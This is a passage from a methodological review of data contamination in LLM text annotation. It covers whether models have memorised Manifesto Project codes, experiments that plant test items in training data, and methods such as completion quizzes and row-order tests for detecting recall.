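This is weaker evidence that the table isn't in the models' weights at all. The answer options were words rather than percentage ranges, and the scale isn't intuitive. The average category takes up less than 2% of a manifesto, so a party that spends 4% on the environment is well above average, but the correct answer is "minor". A model could recall the 4% and still answer "moderate". The questions also asked about the party's priorities in everyday language and used its common English name, which did little to prompt the model to reproduce a row of a dataset. Asking for the figure by its column name would be a stricter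 test.

The study provides even less evidence about the sentence-level codes. A model that had memorised a sentence's code would presumably produce it when shown that sentence, but the study didn't show the models any of the coded sentences. The parties it covered are also not the ones whose figures a model is most likely to have memorised. Attia and Chudziak avoided minor parties because a pilot had shown that the models' knowledge of them was thin and unreliable. If fame makes that much difference within Japan and South Korea, the figures for American or British parties may be easier for models to recall. The models were also at least a generation old when the study appeared in November 2026.

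### Looking the answers up

A model with web search doesn't need to have memorised anything. Attia and Chudziak reran their questions with the correct levels for all four parties in the prompt, and placement accuracy rose from 22.4% to 95.6%. They did this to check that the scale was usable, but it also shows what a successful search could do to a validation score. (It is a best case, because a real search would turn up percentages that the model would still have to convert.)

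The party-level figures are the easiest for a model with search to look up, because anyone can download the file that contains them. The sentence-level codes are harder to reach because the official source requires a key, but a search tool could find copies that other researchers have posted. Using manifestos published after the model's training cut-off doesn't prevent lookup, because the model can find their codes once they are online. Researchers should therefore turn search off during validation and report that they did so.

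### Positions from party names alone

Other researchers have asked models to place parties on the left–right scale without supplying any text. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the names of two European parties at a time and asked which was more right-wing. They did this for every pair and combined the answers into a scale, much as chess ratings combine the results of individual games.

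The resulting positions matched expert and voter judgements more closely than they matched the positions computed from the Manifesto Project's codes. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the model captures a party's reputation rather than the policy content of its programme. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) similarly describes measures from studies that ask models to place US senators as closer to perceptions than to behaviour.

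GPT-3.5's answers agreed least with the project's left–right scores, whereas they should have agreed best with those scores if the model had been reproducing them. As in the Japanese and South Korean study, this shows that the answers didn't come from the scores, but the model could still have memorised them.

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the exercise with newer models on all 347,801 pairs. The correlation with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place European parties, averaged 0.844 for GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and 0.755 for the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-3.5 had reached 0.772. They warn that the expert placements were public before the developers trained these models, so the agreement may partly reflect recall of the survey.

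Denney and DiGiuseppe also ran a rough test of how much such recall matters, using country ratings from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy through expert judgements. Weidmann and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-4o for 53 of the 2023 ratings for each of 171 countries, using data released after the model was trained. GPT-4o's answers correlated with the ratings at 0.63. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI trained after that release, had the same correlation. If models readily memorised such public tables, the newer model should have done better. The comparison is imperfect, because Luna is a cheap model and GPT-4o could have trained on earlier editions with similar ratings. Denney and DiGiuseppe also found that every model did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year, as expected if the models relied on older information about a country.

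Models can also agree about parties for which there are hardly any codes to memorise. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories score 80 parties in the Middle East and North Africa, a region that manifesto coding barely covers. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Gara stresses that this doesn't make the scores right, since models with overlapping training data can share mistakes. In a pilot, having one model rescore the parties from cited documents changed its placements more than switching to another model did, so a model's associations with a party's name can evidently differ from what the documents support.

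A party's reputation can inflate validation results even if the LLM has not memorised the codes. An LLM that scores a whole manifesto can often tell which party wrote it, and could use that party's reputation to produce scores that correlate well with expert placements while making little use of the text. This would also work for other famous parties, but not for obscure ones or for a party that has just changed its positions.

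### How predictable are the manifestos?

If a model has memorised a text, it assigns high probability to each next word. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured this probability for manifesto statements from 2018 onwards, using five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, each before and after instruction training. Their measure is the number of bits a model would need to encode a text, which is lower for more predictable texts. They matched the parties' texts by length because longer texts are easier to predict per character.

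In most languages, how predictable the models found a text depended on which party had written it. Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the most predictable family and 0 to the least, so each family would average 2 if a model treated them all alike. Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 points, depending on the model, while nationalist and radical right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8. The ranking hardly changed with model size or instruction training.

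In the Portuguese results, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B needed an average of 117 bits for a statement by the Socialist Party and 141 for one by the far-right party Chega. The 8-billion-parameter version needed 128 and 152. The larger model predicted the texts better, but the gap between the parties was 24 bits for both models.

Lerner and Yvon were studying political fairness, not contamination, though they note that the texts may have leaked into the models' training data. Their figures don't look like widespread verbatim memorisation. A model that had memorised a statement would need very few bits to predict the rest once the opening words had identified it, and their averages of more than 100 bits are closer to ordinary prediction of a sentence or so. The averages could still be this high if a minority of the statements were memorised.

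The differences between parties could also have causes other than exposure. Social democrats may write in a more conventional style, or the training data may contain more text like theirs. In the European Parliament's proceedings, the traditional centre-left and centre-right groups were also the most predictable, while smaller groups at both the centre and the extremes were less predictable.

A validator has reason to check accuracy separately for each party family. Lerner and Yvon found that models tended to translate less predictable parties' speeches worse. If the same holds for coding, a validation set of mostly mainstream manifestos will overstate how accurately the model codes a radical right party. Lerner and Yvon didn't test coding, so this is only a plausible guess.

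### Halterman and Keith's case for the sentence-level codes

Halterman and Keith are among the few researchers who have explained why they think their Manifesto Project labels are uncontaminated. They judged their sample of 13 manifestos from English-speaking countries and their two datasets on protest and violence "mostly safe" from contamination, but considered the manifestos the riskiest of the three. The manifesto texts and the codebook are online and probably in the training data, so their argument depends on the codes being absent from it. They point out that the project supplies the codes only through an interface that requires registration, and that the models scored lowest on this dataset.

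The registration requirement makes it less likely that a crawler collected the official files, but people can still pass the data on, as Halterman and Keith did when they released their labelled datasets with their paper. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) has since reused their division of the manifesto sentences into training, development and test sets. The models Halterman and Keith tested were already finished, so the release doesn't undermine their results, but a researcher who validates a newer model on the same sentences can't simply cite their assessment. They also claim only that the datasets are unlikely to appear in training data "in their complete form", and a model could memorise part of one.

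The low score is the better argument against memorisation, at least for the model whose results they report in detail. Mistral-7B matched the human label on only 16% of the 1,732 statements in the development set, and missed all 54 statements about market regulation. By the formula S = m + (1 − m)a, the share of labels that the model both recalled and used (m) can't be more than 16%. It was probably much lower, since some correct answers must have come from reading the text.

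That rules out substantial inflation of the score, but not memorisation. Halterman and Keith's prompt used label names such as ENVIRONMENTALISM_POSITIVE, whereas the project uses the number 501 and the name "Environmental Protection". A model that had memorised a sentence followed by "501" would have had to connect that number with a differently worded label, which a 7-billion-parameter model might not be able to do.

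The argument from low performance also stops working as models improve. A model that scores 70% could have recalled many of the codes, which is much less plausible for one that scores 16%. Low scores are therefore evidence against extensive memorisation only in models that few researchers would want to use.

Halterman and Keith could have made a stronger case that one of their four models, OLMo-7B, had not memorised the codes. Its developers publish its training data, so anyone can search the data for manifesto sentences that appear next to their codes. Finding none would be far better evidence than the existence of a registration form, although it would not be evidence about models whose training data are secret.

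Caliskan and colleagues provide similar evidence from a much larger sample. In 2024 they had five models, including GPT-3.5, Gemini 1 and two versions of Llama, assign the project's categories to 140,432 segments from 84 German, British and American manifestos, with the category descriptions in the prompt. They computed each manifesto's left–right score from the models' codes. GPT-3.5 came closest to the human results, with a correlation of 0.86, but all five models made parties look more centrist than the human coders had. The regression results for GPT-3.5 imply that its scores were about half as spread out as the human ones.

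Models that reproduced the human codes from memory would also have matched the human spread. These are famous parties in heavily studied countries, so the result partly fills the gap left by the Japanese and South Korean parties. The models' spread may be narrower because Caliskan and colleagues submitted each segment without the text around it. The models sometimes answered "NA" where a human coder had used the context to choose a category, and every extra "NA" pulls a left-wing or right-wing manifesto's score towards zero. But a model that had memorised the code wouldn't have needed the context.

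## How much does exposure to test data raise scores?

Nobody appears to have measured how much exposure to the Manifesto Project's labels raises an LLM's score on them. Estimates for many other datasets range from no effect to more than 50 percentage points. Some researchers deliberately add test items to a model's training data and measure how much its score rises. Others take released models and compare their scores on public test items with their scores on items they are less likely to have trained on. The first method gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, but researchers have mostly used it on models far smaller than the ones they use for annotation.

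### Planting test items in the training data

One of the oldest experiments is the one that most resembles text annotation. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles mixed with labelled copies of SST-5, a collection of film-review sentences that people have sorted into five grades of sentiment. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the task itself) and tested it on 1,000 sentences from the mix and 1,000 others. When the mix contained 200 copies of the data, the model was almost 40 percentage points more accurate on the sentences from the mix than on the others.

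Magar and Schwartz also tested memorisation before fine-tuning, by blanking out the label and having the model fill it in. With 200 copies, the model did 60 points better on sentences from the mix than on other sentences. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, it still did 15 points better, but after fine-tuning its advantage on the task was less than one point. The model had memorised labels but made little use of them in the task. This is only partly reassuring for annotation, because researchers usually prompt an LLM for the label directly, which is closer to filling in the blank than to the fine-tuned task.

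Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, varied the number of copies, the size of the model and the amount of other text. They trained models from scratch, inserting questions from seven benchmarks (standard public tests) at random points, and kept 10,000 similar questions out. For each question the model chooses among a few possible answers. Accuracy rose steeply with repetition:

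| Model size (parameters) | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

We can convert these gains into the share of answers recalled by rearranging the recall formula as m = (S − a) / (1 − a). With four copies, the smallest model's gain corresponds to recalling about 10% of the answers, and the largest model's to 32%. In preliminary runs, a single copy often changed accuracy by only a point or two, too little to distinguish from chance.

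### Later training can erase a leak

The models in the table were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio once recommended as the best use of computing power. Developers now use many times more text, which weakens the effect of a leak. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on 15 times the recommended amount, 12 copies of a question no longer made a detectable difference. In another run, they put all the copies near the beginning of training, and after enough new text even 144 copies had no effect on accuracy.

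They found the same tendency in OLMo-7B, a much larger model with public training data. They trained an unfinished version on four copies of each of four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points, and then resumed ordinary training. After 13% of the training left in the original schedule, 87% of the gain had disappeared. The later text has to be new for the effect to disappear, however. When they trained a small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the leak's effect persisted.

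Studies disagree about whether test data leaked early or late in training has more effect. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found that late leaks affected the finished model more than early ones, and that copies spread evenly through training had the largest effect. Bordt and colleagues also found the strongest effect for evenly spread copies. Magar and Schwartz, however, found that early leaks raised accuracy by up to 17 points, while late ones gave no advantage on the task, even though the model had memorised many of the labels. Part of the reason may be that the adjustments to the model's weights shrank during training. When Magar and Schwartz kept the size of the adjustments constant, late leaks had more effect.

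For public datasets, the evenly spread case is probably the most realistic, since developers usually shuffle their pretraining data. Including a dataset in fine-tuning is different, because little training follows to weaken the model's memory of it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks to the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples raised it further, to 61.2%, so a leak isn't the only explanation for a sudden improvement.

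### Does the label have to be there?

Kocyigit and colleagues tested this with translation, where the original sentence corresponds to the text in an annotation task and the reference translation to the label. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed the test items, and then put some back as originals alone, translations alone, or both. They scored the output in BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

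Leaking the source texts together with their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 BLEU points and the smaller one's by about 9. Leaking only one of the two had small and inconsistent effects. A second test, on material from the following year, checked whether the models had simply become better translators. Models trained on only one side of each pair improved about equally on both tests, while those trained on complete pairs improved by up to 26 points more on the leaked test. These results support the distinction between text exposure and label exposure, at least for translation, because scores were heavily distorted only when the models had seen the text with its answers.

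The format of the leaked data also affects how much scores rise. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the original and the translation as a pair, laid out as in the test, scores rose more than when they inserted the two as separate documents. Scores rose less still with the translation alone. A model that had trained on the Manifesto Corpus files, with their numeric codes, might therefore benefit less than these experiments suggest.

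Leaked test data can also raise scores in another language. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA3-8B until it had almost completely memorised MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 98.0%. A version trained only on a Spanish translation of the test still reached 80.6% on the English original. Because the exposure was extreme, these results are useful mainly as an upper bound, but they show that translating a leaked dataset doesn't make it safe. A model that had memorised the codes of a German manifesto might use them on the English translation.

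Kocyigit and colleagues also tested three languages they had kept out of the training data, and found no score inflation even with 100 copies of the test examples. A model apparently needs some ability in a language before leaked examples in that language can raise its scores.

### Long answers and short labels

Most experiments that add test data to training use tasks where the model picks from a few options. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead used MATH, competition problems whose solutions the model has to write out. They trained models with up to 344 million parameters on as many as 3,162 copies of the test. Up to about 10 copies barely raised accuracy, but with around 100 it was close to its maximum.

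The gain depended on exact wording. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to that of a clean model, which was practically zero. Long solutions were also harder to recall, especially with random sampling, where the model doesn't always output the likeliest next token. In the largest model, after training on 316 copies of the test data, more random sampling cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and almost completely on solutions of around 400. One wrong token can cause the model to lose the rest of a memorised solution, and a long solution has more places for that to happen.

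A category label is only a word or a number, so a model can recall it with little chance of error. That probably helps explain why four copies of a multiple-choice question had a clear effect, while ten copies of a MATH solution had almost none. The models also differed in size, which has an effect of its own. Bordt and colleagues held the amount of training text constant and found that four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in their smallest model and 20 points in their largest.

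### Overlap in the training data of released models

Researchers usually can't retrain a commercial LLM without the suspect data, but if the training data are available, they can compare the model's scores on test items that appear in the data with its scores on items that don't. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, did this for 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families, which are now several generations old. They searched the training data for passages that matched the test items, then subtracted each model's score on the items with little or no overlap from its score on the whole benchmark.

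Exposure to test data raised the largest Llama model's score by an estimated 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by at least 10 on four other benchmarks. The largest Pythia model mostly gained between 2 and 8 points. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, up to about half the items overlapped with the training data, but none of the models gained measurably. Overlap alone is therefore not a good measure of score inflation.

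These figures don't establish that the overlap caused the higher scores, because test items that appear on many websites may be easier for other reasons. Singh and colleagues also chose the definition of overlap that gave the most statistically significant gain for each model and benchmark, which probably favours large estimates. They argue that developers had missed real effects by defining overlap too strictly. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) had found that models didn't consistently do better on contaminated items, which could mean either that the contamination was harmless or that the method sorted the items badly.

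### Before and after the training cut-off

When the training data are secret, researchers can also compare scores on datasets released before and after the data were collected. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to an early GPT-3.5, on 16 classification datasets. The models were much more likely to beat the majority baseline (always giving the most common label) on datasets released before their training data were collected. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the training data and the model couldn't produce examples of the task when asked. Only one of these combinations scored significantly better than the baseline.

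Recent models' results on the fresh labels of Nakamura and colleagues show that this is no longer true. If it were, LLMs would be almost useless for new annotation tasks. Most of the models Li and Flanigan tested predate ChatGPT, and several were not trained to follow instructions. Li and Flanigan also count training examples for the same task as contamination, though such examples can teach a model to do the task properly.

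Comparisons by date can also confuse exposure with ability. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) studied 69 models and found that those old enough to be free of contamination were also much less capable, so better scores in newer models could reflect exposure, ability or both. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the estimated effect of exposure was strongly positive or clearly negative depending on how they averaged the same results. Li and Flanigan took some precautions, including checking that the newer datasets weren't harder for conventional classifiers, but their comparison can't fully separate exposure from ability either.

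### ChatGPT and the stance datasets

*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) examines a task close to political text coding, in which the model decides whether a tweet is for, against or neutral towards a target such as Hillary Clinton. Shortly after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, other researchers had tested it on SemEval 2016, a public dataset of such tweets. OpenAI used some of its users' input to improve the model, so that test could itself have contaminated later versions.

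Aiyappa and colleagues repeated the test on the 30 January 2023 version and found that macro F1 had risen by an average of 8.6 points. On the 13 February version, it was only 1.9 points above the original result. On P-Stance, a second dataset, the February version was 0.3 points better than the original.

They say this neither proves nor disproves leakage. The January figure is weak evidence for leakage because they entered those tweets by hand, many in the same chat, so earlier tweets could have influenced later answers. In February they used a new chat for each tweet, and most of the gain disappeared. Also, as far as anyone knows, the earlier researchers had sent ChatGPT the tweets without the correct labels. Researchers who enter both texts and labels into a commercial service may still be contaminating the next validation.

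### Rebuilding a public test

Writing new items that are as similar as possible to the public ones allows a cleaner comparison. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). People asked to spot the new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so the new set wasn't harder.

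Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families fairly consistently did worse on them. The best models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation, though the relationship was moderate. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half the new problems.

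*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applies the same idea to the questions about common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The new questions had to pass four tests of whether they could be told apart from the old ones. Three of the 20 models covered were known to reproduce test items exactly, and all three scored substantially higher on the public questions than on the new ones.

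Rewording old test items takes less work than writing new ones. Xiao and Cheng used existing results for 47 public models on four benchmarks, in both the original wording and a paraphrase. They first checked the method on models that had been deliberately exposed to test items, which scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the original wording. Among the public models, the median advantage was zero and 95% were at or below 3.5 points, although one model scored 16.4 points higher on the original wording of GSM8K. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination rarely changes the ranking of models. This is of limited use to a validator, who needs to know how accurate one model is, because a ranking can be right even if every score is too high.

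Paraphrase tests also miss any recall that survives a change of wording. Xiao and Cheng's method failed to detect models that had trained on the paraphrases, though a comparison with entirely new items did detect them. *CleanScore* (2026) estimates from planted leaks that a paraphrase test misses anywhere from about half of the effect to all of it. Its audit of real benchmarks found no advantage that matched the models' likely exposure, but a negative result from paraphrases can't rule out inflated scores.

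A drop in scores on reworded questions doesn't prove memorisation either. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) report that six models lost an average of 7.0 points on 100 MMLU questions when the new wording described key people or things indirectly, which could itself make the questions harder. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored 8.9 points higher on the ordinary paraphrases than on the originals. They also estimate that contamination adds 3 to 5 points, but rather than measuring this, they multiplied accuracy by the share of questions they found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

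### Why the estimates range so widely

The effect varies partly because recall adds little to the score of a model that would do well anyway. Singh and colleagues found that on several benchmarks the larger Llama models did well without overlap and gained less from it than the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues think it likely that the best models showed no drop on GSM1k because they could solve such problems whether or not they had trained on the older GSM8k problems.

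The reassuring results for leading models on school arithmetic therefore don't carry over to every annotation task. A model may sort tweets by an obvious topic so accurately that remembering the published labels would barely raise its score. Remembering them could help much more when the task is to assign one of the Manifesto Project's 56 categories, because even a very capable model will disagree with a fallible human coder on many statements.

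The experiments most like text annotation are those with a small, fixed set of labels, especially Magar and Schwartz's. The multiple-choice experiments are fairly similar, though their options usually change from question to question. Experiments on written solutions and translations are much less similar.

A label chosen from 56 equally likely categories carries log₂ 56 ≈ 5.8 bits of information. Real labels carry less, because some categories are much more common than others and the text makes some of them unlikely. At 5.8 bits each, the labels of all 1.8 million statements in the Manifesto Corpus would take about 1.3 megabytes, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. The model would need more capacity to link each label to its statement, but lack of space is not a good reason to think it hasn't memorised the labels.

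Short labels also make recall hard to recognise. When a model reproduces a 400-token solution word for word, memorisation is by far the best explanation, but when it labels a sentence about rivers "501", it may have recalled the label or inferred it from the sentence.

It is less clear whether a fixed set of categories makes memorisation more or less likely. The same 56 labels recur across a huge number of statements, so a model may mostly learn general rules for assigning them, which is coding ability. But Magar and Schwartz found more memorisation for the five sentiment grades than for two datasets with two or three labels. They suggest this was because the task was harder and the model was less able to pick up other clues. By that reasoning, a scheme with 56 categories would leave a lot to memorise.

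For the Manifesto Project's sentence-level codes, the effect is most likely small. The training data probably contain few copies of most coded statements, and current models train on enormous amounts of other text. By the recall formula, if a model recalled 5% of the codes and would otherwise match 55% of them, its score would rise by about two points. But Kocyigit and colleagues found that their larger model was more sensitive even to a single copy, and none of these experiments planted leaks while pretraining a model anywhere near the size of today's best. If the same model recalled 30% of the codes, its score would rise by 13.5 points.

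Researchers could measure the effect of exposure directly by taking a partly trained open model, adding a random half of a set of coded manifesto statements to its training data in one, four or twelve copies, and resuming ordinary training. Comparing the model's accuracy on the two halves would show how much the exposure still raises scores after that training, for this codebook and in the prompt format that validators use.

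## Can a model's recall of a dataset be tested directly?

A validator usually has to judge one released model and one public dataset, and the simplest test is to ask the model whether it remembers the data. The answer is weak evidence, because a model has no record of its training documents to consult and can describe a dataset fluently after training on papers about it. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could list the columns of a credit dataset that people can download only after registering, but showed no sign of having memorised its rows. Likewise, a model that can name the Manifesto Project's 56 categories may not have memorised any of its coded sentences.

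Recall tests check whether a model can reproduce specific details of a dataset, such as the exact wording of an item. Few of them cover the labels, which matter most to someone validating the model's annotations.

| Test | What the tester needs | Does it reach labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an item from its beginning | Ordinary use of the model | Only if the label is part of the completion |
| Pick the original among reworded copies | Ordinary use of the model | No |
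| Fill in a hidden answer option | Ordinary use of the model | No |
| Compare the original row order with shuffled orders | The model's probabilities for a given text | Not separately from the texts |
| Perplexity and membership inference | The model's probabilities for a given text | Rarely |
| Complete the rows of a table | Ordinary use of the model | Yes, if the rows contain them |
| Search the training data | The training data | Yes, but it shows exposure, not recall |

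### Completing an item from its beginning

The tester gives the model the name of the dataset and the first part of an item, and asks for the rest. An exact or nearly exact completion of a long, unpredictable text is strong evidence of memorisation, but failure is only weak evidence that the model did not see the text in training. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) deliberately trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets, then tested them on 100 of those items using a completion test from their earlier work. The models completed at most one of the 100.

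GPT-4 did little better on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. OpenAI had reported training the model on most of GSM8K's training examples, but GPT-4 completed only 2% of the ones Golchin and Surdeanu tried. One reason may be that commercial models have filters to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text.

The test can cover a label that comes after the text, but the model may infer that label from the text, so almost all the evidence of memory comes from whether the model reproduces the wording. Quasi-sentences are hard to test this way because they are short. Half of one may not identify the manifesto it comes from, and any model could guess the ending of a stock promise about schools and hospitals.

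### Picking the original among reworded copies

Recognising a text is easier than reproducing it, so Golchin and Surdeanu turned the test into a multiple-choice quiz. For each of 100 items, GPT-4 writes four copies in which synonyms replace some of the words. The model under test must pick either the option that matches the dataset exactly or a fifth option, "none of the provided options".

Models tend to favour certain positions whatever the options contain, so the quiz has two stages. In the first, all four texts are reworded copies, and any position the model picks less than a fifth of the time counts as non-preferred. In the second, the tester puts the originals in each non-preferred position in turn and takes the highest score as the maximum estimate of contamination. The minimum estimate is that score corrected for chance with the kappa formula, where the expected agreement is the share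 of first-stage picks that went to the same position.

The test used 100 training items from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. When the options did not include the originals, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. When the originals were at B, it chose them 88 times, compared with 80 times at C and 75 at D. The estimate is therefore 88%, the highest of the three rates. The correction does not change this estimate, because GPT-4 never chose B when the originals were absent.

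The trials with deliberately trained models look encouraging:

| Share of the 100 quiz items that the model had trained on | Maximum estimate across two models and two datasets |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% to 87% |
| 50% | 47% to 49% |
| 0% | 2% to 5% |

The middle row is less accurate than it looks, because two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The published precision and recall imply that the models failed to pick the original for 12% to 30% of the items they had trained on, and picked it for 10% to 26% of the items they hadn't. The quiz may therefore give a fair estimate for a whole dataset but be unreliable for any single item.

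A model could also pass the quiz without remembering the dataset. A person wrote the original, and the other options are the same sentence with some words swapped, so a capable model may pick the original because it reads most naturally. The low scores in the bottom row suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but newer models might be better at spotting the original this way.

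That possibility complicates the results of *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 models the quiz on SARA, a public set of tax-law cases. GPT-4o scored between 24.5% and 29%, and Gemini 3 Pro between 90.5% and 92%. Models with higher quiz scores also tended to answer the tax questions more accurately. Either exposure to the dataset or general ability would explain both results.

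Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause, and they ran a better test by changing the numbers in the cases and the tax rules. On yes-or-no questions that required calculation, GPT-5 fell from 98% to 85% when they changed either the cases or the rules, and to 73% when they changed both. GPT-4o, which had the lowest quiz score, stayed at about 80% throughout. These results would be expected if the newer models had memorised some answers. But the altered questions may also be harder, since many of their false statements differ from the correct tax by only 1% to 5%.

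A more basic limitation for text annotation is that the quiz doesn't test whether a model remembers the labels. When an item has a label, Golchin and Surdeanu attach the correct label to all four options, so the choice depends only on the wording. A high score on the Manifesto Corpus would show that the model recognises the manifestos, which it could have learned from the parties' own websites. Varying the code instead of the wording wouldn't help, because picking the right code for a sentence is the coding task itself.

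### Guessing a hidden answer option

In another test, for multiple-choice questions, the tester hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to write it. A model may know the right answer without having seen the dataset, but it is much less likely to know the exact wording of a wrong one. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that commercial models reproduced the hidden options with high accuracy in the original study.

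Reddy M and Karmakar applied the test to 513 questions from MMLU and six models. They also had the models fill in a hidden word from each question. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, compared with the 13.8% they had found by searching the web. Most of that difference probably comes from their scoring.

They flagged a question if the model supplied the hidden word or if its guess at the hidden option shared at least half its words with the original. They put the chance of guessing the word at about 0.002%, which assumes that the model draws at random from its vocabulary. Language models predict words from context, so a success rate of 47.4% is unremarkable. Wrong options are also partly predictable, because they often resemble the other options in form. The rate at which the models reproduced a hidden option exactly, only 14.2%, is more informative.

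DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to a "distributed" kind of memorisation. More likely, their program misread the model's output, since they also recorded an accuracy of only 29.2% for it on ordinary MMLU questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

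New questions would have shown how often models succeed without memory. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes that comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, so the rate on new questions is a much better baseline than zero.

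These tests do not transfer well to coding with a fixed scheme. The Manifesto Project uses the same 56 categories as the options for every sentence, so filling in a missing option shows only that the model can recall the codebook.

### Comparing row orders

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the rows in a dataset file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order. The tester therefore computes the log probability that the model assigns to the file in its published order and compares it with the log probabilities for many random shuffles of the rows.

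In the simplest version, the p-value is

p = (number of shuffled orders more probable than the original + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

With 99 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.01. A more sensitive version cuts the file into, say, 50 consecutive pieces and shuffles the rows within each. For each piece, the tester subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the original order, then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference across the pieces is above zero.

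Oren and colleagues checked their method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once. For those that appeared ten times or more, it gave p-values below one in ten billion, and in further runs detection became reliable at about four copies. The test then found little evidence of contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), by contrast, reports significant results for several multilingual datasets in 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. One of those datasets, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If its file keeps them together, a model could assign a higher probability to the published order without having trained on it.

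The Manifesto Corpus has the same problem in an extreme form. The sentences of a manifesto follow from one another, so any competent model will assign a higher probability to their real order than to a shuffled one. The party-level table is sorted by country and date, so its order is predictable too. The test would suit a file of coded statements that a researcher had shuffled before publishing, as Oren and colleagues urge dataset creators to do.

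Even then, a model that had memorised the sequence of texts but not their codes could assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders. The test also requires the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services don't.

### Perplexity and membership inference

The same probabilities can show how predictable a single text is to a model. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) measures this as the average number of bits per token and compares a benchmark with two baselines: similar texts that were probably in the training data, and similar texts written after the model was trained. If the benchmark is about as predictable as the first baseline, the model has probably memorised some of it.

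By this measure, GPT-3 and three LLaMA models had memorised much of three reading-comprehension benchmarks but showed no clear sign of having memorised the sample of MMLU. Li tested the reading-comprehension passages, which came from Wikipedia, without their questions and answers. The result is therefore evidence that the models had seen the text, but it doesn't show whether they had seen the labels.

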